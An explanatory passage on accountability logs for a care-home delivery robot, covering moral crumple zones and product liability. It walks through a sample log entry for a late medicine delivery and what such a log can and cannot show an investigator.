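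A log without reasons can also make a person look guiltier than she is. It may record exactly when a nurse received a message and that she didn't react, but not why the robot got into difficulty. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. The Tempe case partly fits this description, since the operator was the only person convicted, although she had been looking away.

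Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person isn't reduced when a third party, such as a nurse or a porter, also contributed to the harm. But national law may allow the manufacturer to recover some of the compensation from the care home. A fair log therefore has to record what the system did to make a person's task possible, including how much warning it gave her, whether the message reached her phone, and how many other messages the robot had sent her that morning. The home should also agree with its staff that it won't use the log to measure how fast they work. Otherwise they have good reason to avoid the robot or switch off its alerts.

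### A log entry for the late delivery

The robot set off at 8:02. This is the entry for the moment when it changed its route:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 08:02:41.3, with the clock 0.4 seconds ahead of the call-bell system |
| Software | Planner 4.2.1, person detector 2.8, map from the previous evening |
| Command | "Medicine to room 12 by 08:05", from the nurse's phone at 08:01:50 |
| Sensor input | Scanner: obstacle in the east corridor, stationary for 20 seconds, leaving a gap of 0.45 m. Camera: outline matches a trolley |
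| Options | East corridor: impassable. Garden: ramp too steep. Dining room: arrival at 08:09 |
| Chosen action | Dining room |
| Reason | Check "gap of at least 0.80 m" failed after the 20-second wait |
| Message | "A trolley is blocking the east corridor. I will be four minutes late." Reached the nurse's phone at 08:02:44, not opened by 08:09 |
| Chain code | Matches the code held by the insurer |

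The call-bell system shows that the resident rang from the floor at 8:06:50. An investigator could conclude that the fall came before the robot arrived, and that the robot took the detour because it had registered an obstacle. The scanner and camera readings match, so floor glare is an unlikely explanation. The nurse's phone received the warning more than two minutes before the medicine was due, so she would have had just enough time to bring a dose herself.

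The entry doesn't show who left the trolley there, or when. It doesn't show whether the nurse ignored the message, saw it on a locked screen or was busy helping someone else. Nor does it show whether the resident got up because of the delay. Only she can tell the investigator that, and she may not remember. The home required this entry in the contract. The law might not have required it, because the robot follows a fixed behaviour tree and choosing a route isn't a safety function.

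According to the rest of the log, the robot sent the resident no message between 8:05 and 8:09. This wasn't a malfunction, since the contract requires the robot to warn the nurse, but not the resident, about a delay. An investigator who looked only at the unopened message would blame the nurse and miss that the home and the maker had never planned for anyone to tell the resident.
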